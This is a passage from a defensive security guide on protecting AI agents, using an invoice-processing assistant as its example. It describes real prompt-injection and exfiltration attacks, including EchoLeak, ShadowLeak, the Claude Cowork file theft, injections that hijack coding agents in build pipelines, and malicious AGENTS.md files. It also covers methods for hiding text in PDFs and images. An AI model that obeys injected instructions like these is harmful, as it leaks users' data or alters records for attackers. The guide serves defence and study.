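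Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

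*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar later attack in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send the data it found in a request to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have missed it. TechRadar reported that in June 2026 Microsoft patched another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which let data out through Bing.

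A rule about who may receive email can also fail in this way. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could send an attacker data, including links for downloading the user's files, as Willison explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026).

The operator of the accounts assistant should therefore add web fetching to the list of actions. When the assistant requests a page, the site's owner receives the full address, and a misled model could put a supplier's details in that address.

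### A form field and an email action

CVE-2026-21520 is the public vulnerability listing for a flaw in Copilot Studio. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that an attacker could type instructions into an ordinary SharePoint form, and the text would become part of the agent's input. Adversa AI adds that data left through an email action connected to the agent.

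This attack didn't exceed any permissions either. The form was there for people to fill in, the agent's job included reading it, and the operator had allowed the agent to send email. An inventory would list the attack as one source, the form, paired with one action, sending email.

Capsule Security reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. According to Claw Times, a small news site, Capsule found that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. That is plausible because a patch can block one version of the attack while the agent still reads the form and sends email. Salesforce, whose Agentforce product had a similar flaw, fixed the reported case and made human confirmation the default for email actions. Because the confirmation applies to sending email, it should also help against injections from other sources.

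### File theft through an approved domain

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a way to steal those files. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential documents and gives it a file from the internet that contains a hidden injection. The injection leads the agent to upload one of the user's documents to Anthropic's own file service with the attacker's access key, which puts the document in the attacker's account. The agent needed no approval, and the attack also worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

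To prevent this kind of theft, Cowork could by default contact only approved domains, which included Anthropic's, as Willison notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). The harness enforced the list correctly, but the list controlled only which server the agent could contact, not whose account on that server received the file. Many companies would approve the domain of a file-sharing service or a code host, where an attacker can also open an account.

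PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the theft to known but unresolved flaws in how Anthropic isolates the environment where Claude runs code. Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine. An operator with a similar list could ask the vendor whether the harness can block access keys other than the company's own.

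### Coding agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test and release software. Some companies now run coding agents in these pipelines to sort bug reports or review proposed changes, often with nobody watching. The pipeline usually holds credentials, and on a public project any stranger can submit text.

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An outsider could begin an attack with a single GitHub issue, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). Witts reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026) that the attacks worked on the vendors' own code repositories and in their default configurations.

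Anthropic's pipeline leaked credentials although each step was permitted. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how the agent took shell commands from a stranger's text. The harness approved the commands because they looked safe, and published their output by default. Reading a credential or publishing output does little harm unless the published output contains the credential. Meged reported several such routes. Anthropic closed each one and paid him, but he kept finding others.

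OpenAI's Codex had a problem much like the changed ledger entry. When several stages of a workflow shared a workspace, one stage could write something there that the next stage trusted. The sandbox protected a list of paths, but the list depended on assumptions about what needed protection.

Google's Gemini CLI failed differently, because it did not enforce one of the configured restrictions when the command ran. Meged had used the security configuration that Google's documentation recommends for pipelines with untrusted input. Google's advisory has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a flaw in versions before 0.39.1 that let a crafted settings file run commands before the sandbox started. At the time of disclosure, nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of any of the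 three agents.

An operator could have found the weaknesses in the Anthropic and OpenAI pipelines with an inventory that included published output and shared files. That inventory would not have revealed the Gemini flaw, because the restriction was supposed to block the route, so the operator would have had to test whether it worked. An update can fix a restriction that the program fails to enforce, but if every step is permitted, the operator may have to remove a source, an action or the credentials.

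Meged recommends following everything the agent outputs or can alter to the next stage that uses it, and checking what that stage is permitted to do. For the accounts assistant, this means asking who reads the supplier records after the assistant changes them, and which other programs act on them.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, by Forever Security, which sells security software, describes an attack through an instruction file on a customer's computer. The company says its product stopped a coding agent from installing a package that researchers already knew to be malicious. The agent was following a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Codex reads files with that name when it starts and treats them as project instructions.

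A website can save a file to the Downloads folder under a name it chooses, without the user clicking anything. Operating systems warn people before they run a downloaded program, but they don't warn about text files. If the user later starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent may load the text as instructions. Forever Security reports that the file it found led the agent to change its own configuration, after which an attacker could run code on the machine or take the user's login token.

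The company reproduced the attack on Codex with the original file, and also on Claude Code, which is good evidence that the route works. Nobody knows how the customer got the file, so the tests don't show that it came from a website. Forever Security's estimate of the exposure is weaker evidence because it comes from its own customers. The report is also inconsistent about what it counted. In one place it says that about half of the companies measured had employees running coding agents, and in another that about half of customers ran one inside the Downloads folder.

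Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are designed to follow such files. That seems too generous to the vendors, who could at least require the user's approval before an agent loads instructions from a folder that websites can write to. Until they do, operators should treat the Downloads folder as untrusted and prevent agents from starting there. They should also check whether an agent can change its own configuration, since an attacker who controls it may be able to permit more actions.

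## Confine the programs that open untrusted files

When an agent is allowed to read a file, it is also allowed to run a parser on it, and the parser's process often has far more rights than the job requires. For example, the easiest way to build the accounts assistant is to have the harness call a PDF library directly. The library then runs inside the harness's process, which also holds the credentials for the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system.

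The permission gate can't distinguish a malformed invoice from a valid one, because it runs before any program has opened the file. The flaw in the parser determines what the attacker can do next.

### Files that choose what code to run

Many programs save data to a file and later rebuild the data from that file, a step called deserialization. This step is unsafe if the file can specify any kind of object for the program to build, because building some objects runs code, and whoever writes the file then chooses that code.

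Docling, an open-source tool that converts documents for AI systems, had a flaw that could let a malicious file run an attacker's commands. *CVE-2026-24009*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, traces the flaw to Docling's core library, which read YAML, a text format for structured data, using a PyYAML loader that could build dangerous objects. Oligo Security found the flaw, and its account, *Docling RCE* (Lumelsky, 2026), reports that the commands would run with the privileges of the Docling process. Parsing would finish without a crash or an obvious error, so a permission gate would have recorded one successful read.

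In version 2.48.4, the maintainers fixed the flaw by switching to PyYAML's safe loader. Users who couldn't upgrade Docling could upgrade PyYAML to version 5.4 or later instead.

The two accounts disagree about how many users were at risk. Lumelsky writes that an attacker only had to supply a malicious document. NVD limits the flaw to applications that had an older PyYAML and passed untrusted YAML to one function. NVD's description is more precise, and Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks. If NVD is right, a PDF invoice would not have triggered the flaw. Lumelsky's point about dependencies still holds, because PyYAML is often installed with another library and an operator may not know it is there.

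### Documents that fetch other files

XML, a text format that many document types use internally, lets a file refer to content stored elsewhere. A parser that follows these references can fetch a file on the same computer or a page on the company's internal network. An attack that exploits this behavior is called XML external entity injection.

Apache Tika, a Java toolkit that extracts text from many file formats, was vulnerable through XFA forms, which are XML forms inside PDFs. According to NVD's entry for *CVE-2025-54988*, an attacker could read sensitive data or make Tika send requests to internal resources and outside servers. A stranger who sends an invoice could therefore use the parser's access to the disk and the network, though not run code. If the sensitive data ends up in the extracted text, the model receives it as part of the invoice and could be misled into emailing it to the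 attacker. The gate again allows a single read, because the parser makes all the other requests itself.

NVD published the first advisory in August 2025 and recommended version 3.2.2. In December, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) reported that the first advisory had listed too few components. The attack entered through Tika's PDF module, but the flaw and its fix were in the core library, so an operator could have upgraded only the PDF module in August and remained vulnerable for more than three months. In the older 1.x releases, the PDF parser was in another package that the first advisory had not mentioned.

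Similar flaws keep appearing. *CVE-2026-54079* (2026), a vulnerability record republished by Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE), describes one in veraPDF, a program that checks whether PDFs conform to certain standards. Another INCIBE record, *CVE-2026-46722* (2026), describes one in a file indexer. Once an attacker got a crafted spreadsheet or presentation into an indexed folder, the indexer could read local files and write their contents into the search index. No agent had to request the crafted file, so a gate on the agent's reads would not have applied.

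### Memory corruption in native code

Parsers written in C or C++ can have buffer overflows and similar memory errors. A malformed file can trigger such an error and overwrite memory outside the space meant for it, which may give the attacker control of the program.

PDFium, the library that opens PDFs in Google's Chrome browser, had at least two such flaws in 2026. *CVE-2026-2648* (2026), an entry in OSV, an open database of software flaws, describes one from February that let attackers use a crafted PDF to write outside the allotted memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6305* (2026) describes one from April that let attackers use a crafted PDF to run code of their choice "inside a sandbox". Google fixed both in new versions of Chrome.

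Chrome's sandbox makes a large difference because an attacker needs a second flaw to escape it. But PDFium also runs outside Chrome. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) includes it among the parsers that feed documents to language models, and LangChain has a document loader built on it. An operator who calls that loader from an ordinary Python program runs PDFium without Chrome's sandbox, and updating Chrome does not update that copy.

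A gate cannot distinguish this attack from the other two. Code that has taken over the parser can return a plausible invoice, in which case the harness has no error to report.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, allows code that handles dangerous files to combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy input, an unsafe implementation language, and high privilege (*The Rule Of 2*). Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates this design rule to 2019. Meta's similarly named Rule of Two concerns an agent's powers rather than the parsers it uses.

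Chromium considers input untrustworthy if it comes from an arbitrary source on the internet or has a complicated format, and almost every useful format is complicated. It considers a language unsafe if the language allows memory errors, as C and C++ do. It treats privilege as relative, but a process that runs under a person's account has high privilege because it can do anything that person can.

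An invoice parser written in C++ and running in the accounts assistant's harness breaks Chromium's rule because it combines untrusted input, an unsafe language and no sandbox. The operator has to remove one of the three. The operator can't realistically treat the invoices as trusted, since Chromium requires cryptographic proof that data comes from a trusted organisation, and the assistant must open invoices from companies it has never dealt with. The operator therefore has to use a parser written in a safer language or run the parser in a sandbox.

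A safe language protects an agent less than Chromium's rule might suggest, so the operator should sandbox the parser whatever language it uses. Chromium wrote the rule mainly to prevent memory errors, and it counts Python and Java as safe languages. Docling's library is in Python and Tika is in Java, so the rule would let both run with high privilege, yet both let a hostile file do serious damage. A library that appears to be written in a safe language may also be a thin layer over C++, which Chromium treats as unsafe.

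Chromium's developers acknowledge that the rule has stopped them from shipping some features and that splitting work among many more processes would reduce efficiency. Some Chromium code still breaks the rule, including the networking process on Windows. The rule is easier for an accounts department to follow, because a browser has to open pages almost instantly, while an invoice can usually wait a few seconds.

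### How to confine the invoice parser

The operator should start by moving the parser into a separate process, with a new one for each invoice so that a compromised parser cannot affect the next file. Tika can already parse in separate processes. Apache Tika's *Security* explains that if a file exhausts the memory, hangs or causes a crash, Tika stops that process and starts another, which keeps the application running. But a separate process is not enough on its own, because under the same user account it can normally read the same files and open the same network connections as the application.

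Apache Tika's *Security Model* states that Tika is not a security boundary. It says operators should assume that a hostile file may take over the parsing process, and should add sandboxing, network isolation, resource limits and least privilege themselves.

The new process must have no credentials, so the harness has to start the parser with no environment variables and block its access to files that contain passwords or tokens. The process must also have no network access, which stops the requests that the Tika flaw made possible and prevents an attacker who has taken over the parser from uploading anything directly.

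Some operators run a parser as a server that the harness contacts over the network. Tika's server doesn't authenticate callers, and the Apache Tika project warns that a web page open in a browser on the same machine may be able to reach the server even if it accepts only local connections. The accounts assistant opens supplier websites, so an operator who uses this design should run the browser on a different machine. It is simpler to start the parser as a local program, pass it the file, and collect the output when it finishes.

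The parser should receive a read-only copy of one invoice and a temporary folder that the harness deletes afterwards. That way, it can't read anyone else's invoices or alter the original, which the company may need as evidence.

The harness also needs to limit the file's size and page count, and the memory, disk space and time the parser may use. Operators should check what each limit in their parser covers. When Tika runs inside the application's process, its output limits restrict how much text it produces but not how much work it does. When it runs in a separate process, its limits cover memory and time, but not everything its libraries write to disk. For invoices, an operator might start with limits of 20 pages and 30 seconds, then adjust them after testing them on a few months of genuine invoices.

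The assistant should accept invoices only as PDFs, because each additional format adds a parser that an attacker could exploit. Checking the file name does not enforce this. Tika's maintainers warn that attackers can craft files to defeat its detection of file types. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57259* (2026) and CVE Program's *Foxit PDF Editor/Reader XDP XFA XXE arbitrary local file read* (2026) record a flaw in Foxit's PDF software that involved an XML document disguised as a PDF. The operator should disable the parsers for other formats so that they cannot open a disguised file. The flaws in Tika and veraPDF both involved XFA forms in PDFs, and most companies could probably refuse invoices that contain these forms.

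Components that start other programs should also be removed. Tika has three that an administrator can configure to run external commands. One of them can start a program as soon as the application looks up which file types it supports, before anyone has opened a document.

Operators have to patch every library the parser loads, including those that came with other libraries. After an update, they should check which versions the running parser has loaded, because the Tika and Docling flaws were each in a component that users might not have thought to check. Confinement limits the damage if an attacker exploits a flaw before the operator installs the update, but it isn't a reason to delay updating.

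Finally, the harness should accept only simple output. Chromium converts complicated formats inside a sandbox and passes the result to more privileged code in a form with very few possible structures, such as a plain grid of pixels for an image. The privileged code then needs only a small, reliable parser. For an invoice, the harness could accept only plain text up to a fixed length and one pixel image of each page.

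This check makes the output safe to open, but its content still can't be trusted. The Apache Tika project describes its output as untrusted because it can contain whatever the document did, including links that run scripts and spreadsheet cells that look like formulas. The invoice text is also untrusted, even when every character in it is allowed.

An operator can test the confinement without an exploit by running a harmless program in the parser's place. The program should fail when it tries to read a file outside the temporary folder, look for credentials, or open a connection.

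### A sandbox around the whole agent

Codex and Claude Cowork both have a sandbox that restricts every program the agent starts, not just parsers. This protects the rest of the computer much better than filters that search shell commands for dangerous words.

But the agent's sandbox has to allow everything the agent needs. The accounts assistant must reach the mail service, the ledger and the payment system, so a parser in the same sandbox can reach them too. A sandbox around the parser alone can block access to all three. The operator should use both, with the parser's stricter sandbox inside the agent's.

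Sandboxes also differ in strength. Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an attacker out. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is usually harder to escape, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

The agent as a whole needs a network connection, so the operator has to filter its traffic. A proxy outside the sandbox passes connections to approved hosts and refuses the rest. Unlike a rule on tool calls, the filter applies to any program in the sandbox, including one an attacker controls. It has to cover internal addresses as well as the public internet, since an attacker could use the Tika flaw to reach both. It also has to control name lookups, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up.

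Filtering can't prevent every leak. In the Claude Cowork theft, the data went to an attacker's account on an approved host. The accounts assistant also visits supplier websites, so its list of approved hosts would be long and constantly changing. The operator could move web fetching into a separate process that has wide network access but no credentials or company files. An attacker who took over that process through a compromised web page could then reach the internet but couldn't use it to send out those credentials or files.

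### Text that a person does not see

Even a flawless parser can give the model text that differs from what the clerk sees on the page. A PDF stores instructions for drawing characters separately from information about which text those characters represent. A viewer uses the drawing instructions, while a text extractor uses the text information, and the standard doesn't require the two to match.

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the text a program extracts from a file differ from the text a person sees. The simplest hide extra text from people by making it white, transparent or too small to see, by placing it outside the page or under another object, or by putting it in a layer that is switched off. Other methods change how visible text is extracted. A font can show one letter but record it as another, and a label intended for screen readers can replace a whole phrase. The order of text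 in the file can also differ from its order on the page, so an extractor may read down the columns of a table when a person would read across. Some extractors produce the wrong text when font information is missing.

This is particularly dangerous for invoices. The clerk could see the supplier's real account number on the page while the model receives the attacker's. In one set of tests, Liu and Ming altered a short code in almost the same way, and services returned the altered version when asked for the code in the document.

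All 16 parsing programs in the study gave misleading text for some of the 25 methods. Among the programs that can both display PDFs and extract their text, Adobe Acrobat was vulnerable to 9 methods and PDFium to 22. The researchers then submitted PDFs to seven commercial AI services in March 2026. Each was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 methods, counting any method that succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Most of the successful methods worked in at least eight of the ten. When the researchers removed the alterations and repeated the tests, none of the 1,260 runs produced the attacker's text.

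These tests used false statements and altered answers, not instructions. They show that the hidden text reached the model and that the model treated it as part of the document, but they don't show that the model would have obeyed a hidden command. An attacker who wants a wrong account number in a payment doesn't need the model to obey a command, only to treat the false number as part of the document.

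A better model is unlikely to solve the problem. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15 methods, which suggests that the software that prepares PDFs for all three mattered more than the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 methods through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Operators should test the exact route their documents take, and test again when the vendor or route changes.

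Other inputs have the same weakness. A PDF's metadata, such as its title and author fields, can contain text that doesn't appear on the page. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were also invisible to visitors. Images can hide text too, because many systems shrink an image before giving it to the model, and shrinking combines or discards pixels. An attacker who knows the method can arrange the pixels so that words appear only in the smaller version. Anyone checking for such words needs to look at the resized copy.

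### Reading the page as a person would

The most direct remedy is to render each page as an image and have a vision model or optical character recognition (OCR) software read it. Text that leaves no mark on the page then can't reach the model. Liu and Ming consider this the best defence against differences between what the page shows and the text extracted from the file, provided the system applies it every time.

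All 25 methods failed against Google's Gemini 3 web chat in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 worked when the researchers placed the altered page at the end of a 120-page document. The researchers infer that the service switches to text extraction for long documents, perhaps to save money. It gave users no sign of the change. An operator can avoid depending on the service's choice by rendering the pages in the company's own parser and refusing invoices over 20 pages.

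Rendering has other drawbacks. With OCR, it took more than 20 seconds per document on a collection of academic papers, although a two-page invoice should take much less. OCR can misread a digit in an account number. A vision model may also read print too small or faint for a busy clerk to notice. The renderer is also a complicated parser, so it belongs in the same confined process as the text extractor.

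Scanning the file's structure for attackers' methods is much faster. Liu and Ming built a scanner that took less than 0.3 seconds per document on the same papers. It recognised all 25 methods, but they had designed its rules around those methods. It missed two of seven samples from another toolkit, and one of the missed samples hid text in metadata. It also raised a font warning for 6.8 percent of the academic papers. The 30 warnings that the researchers checked by hand all had harmless causes. The scanner is useful for choosing which files to examine more closely, as the researchers recommend, but a warning would be a poor reason to reject an invoice automatically.

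A detector can also learn from examples. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions, and trained a detector on the files' structure and text. On 2,919 files it had not seen, the detector scored 0.960 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. PromptGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, received only the extracted text, which no longer showed that the instructions had been invisible, and it missed many of the attacks.

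Those results come from artificial one-page documents, which can make text-only detection look better than it is. A simple model that counted words got a perfect score, but further checks showed it had relied on accidental traces of how the researchers made the files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their own detector would work broadly on real documents or on new ways of hiding text.

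For the accounts assistant, the best use of the extra effort is to extract the invoice's text, read the rendered page as well, and compare the supplier's name, the amount and the account number in the two versions. If any of these differ, the harness refers the invoice to a member of staff. Comparing the whole document would cause many more false alarms, because the two versions often order tables and columns differently even when the invoice is harmless.

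These measures don't remove visible instructions. An attacker can put them in ordinary print among the payment terms on page three, where the clerk is unlikely to look. The extracted text will match the page, and a confined parser that works correctly will pass the instructions to the model.

### What a compromised invoice parser can reach

Suppose an attacker's invoice exploits a flaw that nobody has patched and takes complete control of the parser.

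| Target | Parser in the harness's own process | Confined parser |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts mailbox | Reads messages and sends email from the company's address | No access |
| Supplier ledger | Changes any record that the harness's credential covers | No access |
| Payment system | Requests payments without going through the gate | No access |
| Internal network and internet | Contacts internal servers and uploads stolen data | No connection |
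| Other invoices | Reads all those that the harness can open | Reads only the invoice it is parsing |
| Text and images given to the model | Chooses all of them | Chooses all of them, within the limits on length and format |

Without confinement, the attacker can defeat even the payment rule, the strongest of the operator's three. The harness compares each account with the verified list, but code running in the harness's process can skip the comparison and use the payment credential directly. The rule would still work only if the bank or the payment system enforced the list itself. The mail service still limits the attacker to the accounts mailbox, but the attacker can read everything in it.

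With confinement, the attacker has to go through the model and the gate again. The payment rule applies, so an unlisted account number goes to a member of staff. To do more, the attacker would need a second flaw, either in the sandbox or in the small program that checks the parser's output.

The last row of the table barely changes. A compromised parser can fake both the text and the page image, so comparing them no longer reveals anything. Staff who review payments should therefore open the original invoice in a separate, sandboxed viewer. But an attacker who can only choose what the model reads can do little more than a stranger who sends the company an ordinary invoice with instructions in it.

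## Keep untrusted reading apart from the power to act

Confining the parser limits an attacker to controlling little more than the text the model reads. How much harm this text can do depends on the agent's other powers, so the operator has to choose which powers to remove and how much usefulness to lose.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison warns against combining three capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them by collecting the private data and sending it out. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot had the first two capabilities, and the employee's browser supplied the third by loading an image.

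The accounts assistant has the whole trifecta, since it can read strangers' emails, search the mailbox and the ledger, and send email. Removing any one of these powers would prevent this kind of theft. But a stranger's email could still get the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, because that attack doesn't have to send anything out of the company.

A later rule from Meta covers both attacks. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

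- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, for example by altering a record, or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window, so the model no longer has any text from the previous one. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. Meta requires at least supervision, through human approval of its actions or another reliable check.

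Meta's main example is an invented email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could also remove C by letting the assistant send email only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. Removing C keeps most of the assistant's usefulness, because it can still send email but an attacker can't choose who receives it.

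The session limit is the weakest part of the rule, because the accounts assistant's ledger persists between sessions. If the assistant writes a false note in the ledger during one session and reads it in another, the later session has processed untrusted input, even if the assistant never opened a stranger's email in that session.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, an agent could do research on the web and then read internal systems, if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before reading them. The web pages are still in its context, so the harness must not restore that ability later in the session. The harness should also remove the agent's permission to change records, since property C covers both communicating and making changes.

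### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as stolen data. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled untrusted input combined with the power to change state as "safe". An agent with both can do harm without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

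Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, whether or not its data is private. An agent without B may write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to the user's security, such as a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. On Ayzenberg's reading, an assistant that reads invoices and updates supplier records has all three properties, because the records are a sensitive system. An operator might count only two if the records contain nothing confidential. The same reading covers any system where a change is worth preventing, so in practice an agent that has read untrusted text should not change anything important without supervision.

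*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) had already stated nearly the same principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The accounts assistant needs to read invoices and use the ledger to do its job, so property C is the only one left to restrict. The operator could require a clerk to approve every email, record change and payment, but the clerk would have to examine a great many requests. It's better to reduce how many actions need approval, either by granting narrower permissions or by dividing the agent.

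### Permissions for one task or one record

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes a separate policy for each task. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The policy lists the permitted tools and the conditions their arguments must meet, and ordinary code rejects any call the policy doesn't explicitly allow. The same model may propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more, and by then an attacker's text can influence the model.

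Progent applies these policy changes automatically only if the new policy allows no tool call that the old one would have blocked. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies for all possible tool-call arguments, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs more tools, and the user must approve expanding the policy to allow them. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that name. The agent then reads a recent email containing an instruction to forward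 the inbox to an attacker. Even if this leads the drafting model to propose permission to send email, the solver flags the change as another expansion, which the user can refuse.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it reduced the rate from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. The researchers report that the agents remained about as good at ordinary tasks, with at most a marginal loss with other models. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools without considering their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and made the agents less useful than Progent did.

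To imitate a careless user, the researchers had set Progent to approve every expansion, so the solver contributed nothing to these results. The protection came entirely from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. Even the initial policy, left unchanged, reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so this review need not take much of a user's time.

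Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, a model that was already more resistant, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent. However, the researchers acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. For example, an attacker might persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

The accounts assistant would benefit from this approach if the clerks made narrow requests. If a clerk asked it to pay one invoice, the policy could let it open that invoice, read that supplier's record and prepare one payment to the supplier's verified account, while blocking all email and all changes to records. But if a clerk asks it to deal with the morning's mail, almost any action might be necessary, so the policy can't exclude much. The operator should therefore give the clerks separate buttons for common jobs instead of one open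 chat box.

Permissions can also cover only part of an application's data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system in which each application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission allows an action on part of the hierarchy, such as reading the events for July 2026. Before each call, the system works out which permissions the call needs and blocks it if the user hasn't granted them. With this system, an operator could let the assistant change contact details in the supplier ledger but not bank details.

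AC4A hides protected parts of a web page from agents that use a browser, so an agent could read one month of a calendar without seeing the rest. Parts that no rule covers stay visible, so a change to the website could expose private data until somebody updates the rules.

When AC4A blocks an agent, it can ask the user for permission, look for another way to do the task, or have a model work out the missing permission and wait for approval. A fourth mode grants the missing permission automatically. Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode isn't secure, and an operator should never use it with untrusted content.

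Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These case studies illustrate how the permissions work but don't measure how often attacks succeed. Sharma and Grossman also caution that access control can't directly prevent prompt injection. It limits what a misled agent can reach.

Narrow permissions make agents somewhat less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, considers granting permissions only when a task requires them and revoking them immediately afterwards. It notes that this would make agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

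### Check whether the agent needs each permission

Operators often grant a permission because it is listed in a vendor's instructions or because it might be useful one day. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test requests for permissions. It examines instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, which can include requests for access that the programmer's task doesn't need.

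Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename a function, but the instruction file includes a step to upload an archive to another computer first. Aletheia uses a model to translate the file into a list of requested permissions, which here are to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. Aletheia then runs the task in a sandbox with all the permissions, and again with each one removed in turn. The agent receives the same instruction file every time.

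If the agent produces working code both with and without a permission, Aletheia treats that permission as unnecessary for the task and flags the file as suspicious. It first checks that removing the permission reduced the agent's access. Removing permission to read one file, for example, makes no difference if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the researchers' test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. But the researchers used only one model and one task, renaming a function, which needs very little access. A malicious request for credentials or a network connection is bound to look unnecessary for that task, and a legitimate instruction to publish a new release could look just as unnecessary.

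The method also misses attacks that need no extra permission. An agent that renames functions must be able to edit the source code, so an instruction to add a security flaw to that code could pass the test.

The operator of the accounts assistant could use the same approach on a test copy, removing one permission at a time and repeating a few months of work, including rare jobs such as closing the year's accounts. If the assistant can still do everything without permission to change supplier records, the operator should withdraw that permission. Before withdrawing two permissions, the operator should test the assistant without both, because each may have made up for the loss of the other.

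### Divide the agent

Even with narrow permissions, the same model may read an invoice and request the payment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. It proposes more limited agents whose structure restricts what untrusted text can affect.

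One design fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For a request to pay an invoice, the model might plan to read the invoice, look up the supplier and prepare a payment. The harness carries out only those steps, so an instruction in the invoice can't add a step, such as emailing the ledger to an attacker. However, Willison explains that the instruction can still affect the content that one step passes to the next. In this example, it can change the payment amount. A fixed plan also can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the agent has to read the email to know the steps.

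Another design gives each document to a separate model that can return only a very limited answer. In an example Willison describes, an agent must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant, and the system then sends the relevant files. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent, but they can't influence the decision about any other file or change who receives the files.

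Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had earlier proposed a more flexible division for an assistant with access to private data. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. For example, the privileged model can have the quarantined model summarize an email, then refer to the summary only by a label such as "summary 1". Ordinary code replaces the label with the text when it displays the summary, so the privileged model never receives any instructions in the email.

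Separating reading from acting makes some tasks harder. The privileged model can't adjust its plan in response to the email's contents because it doesn't receive them. The developer has to anticipate which facts the model will need and provide a safe way to pass them on.

### An invoice reader that returns only fields

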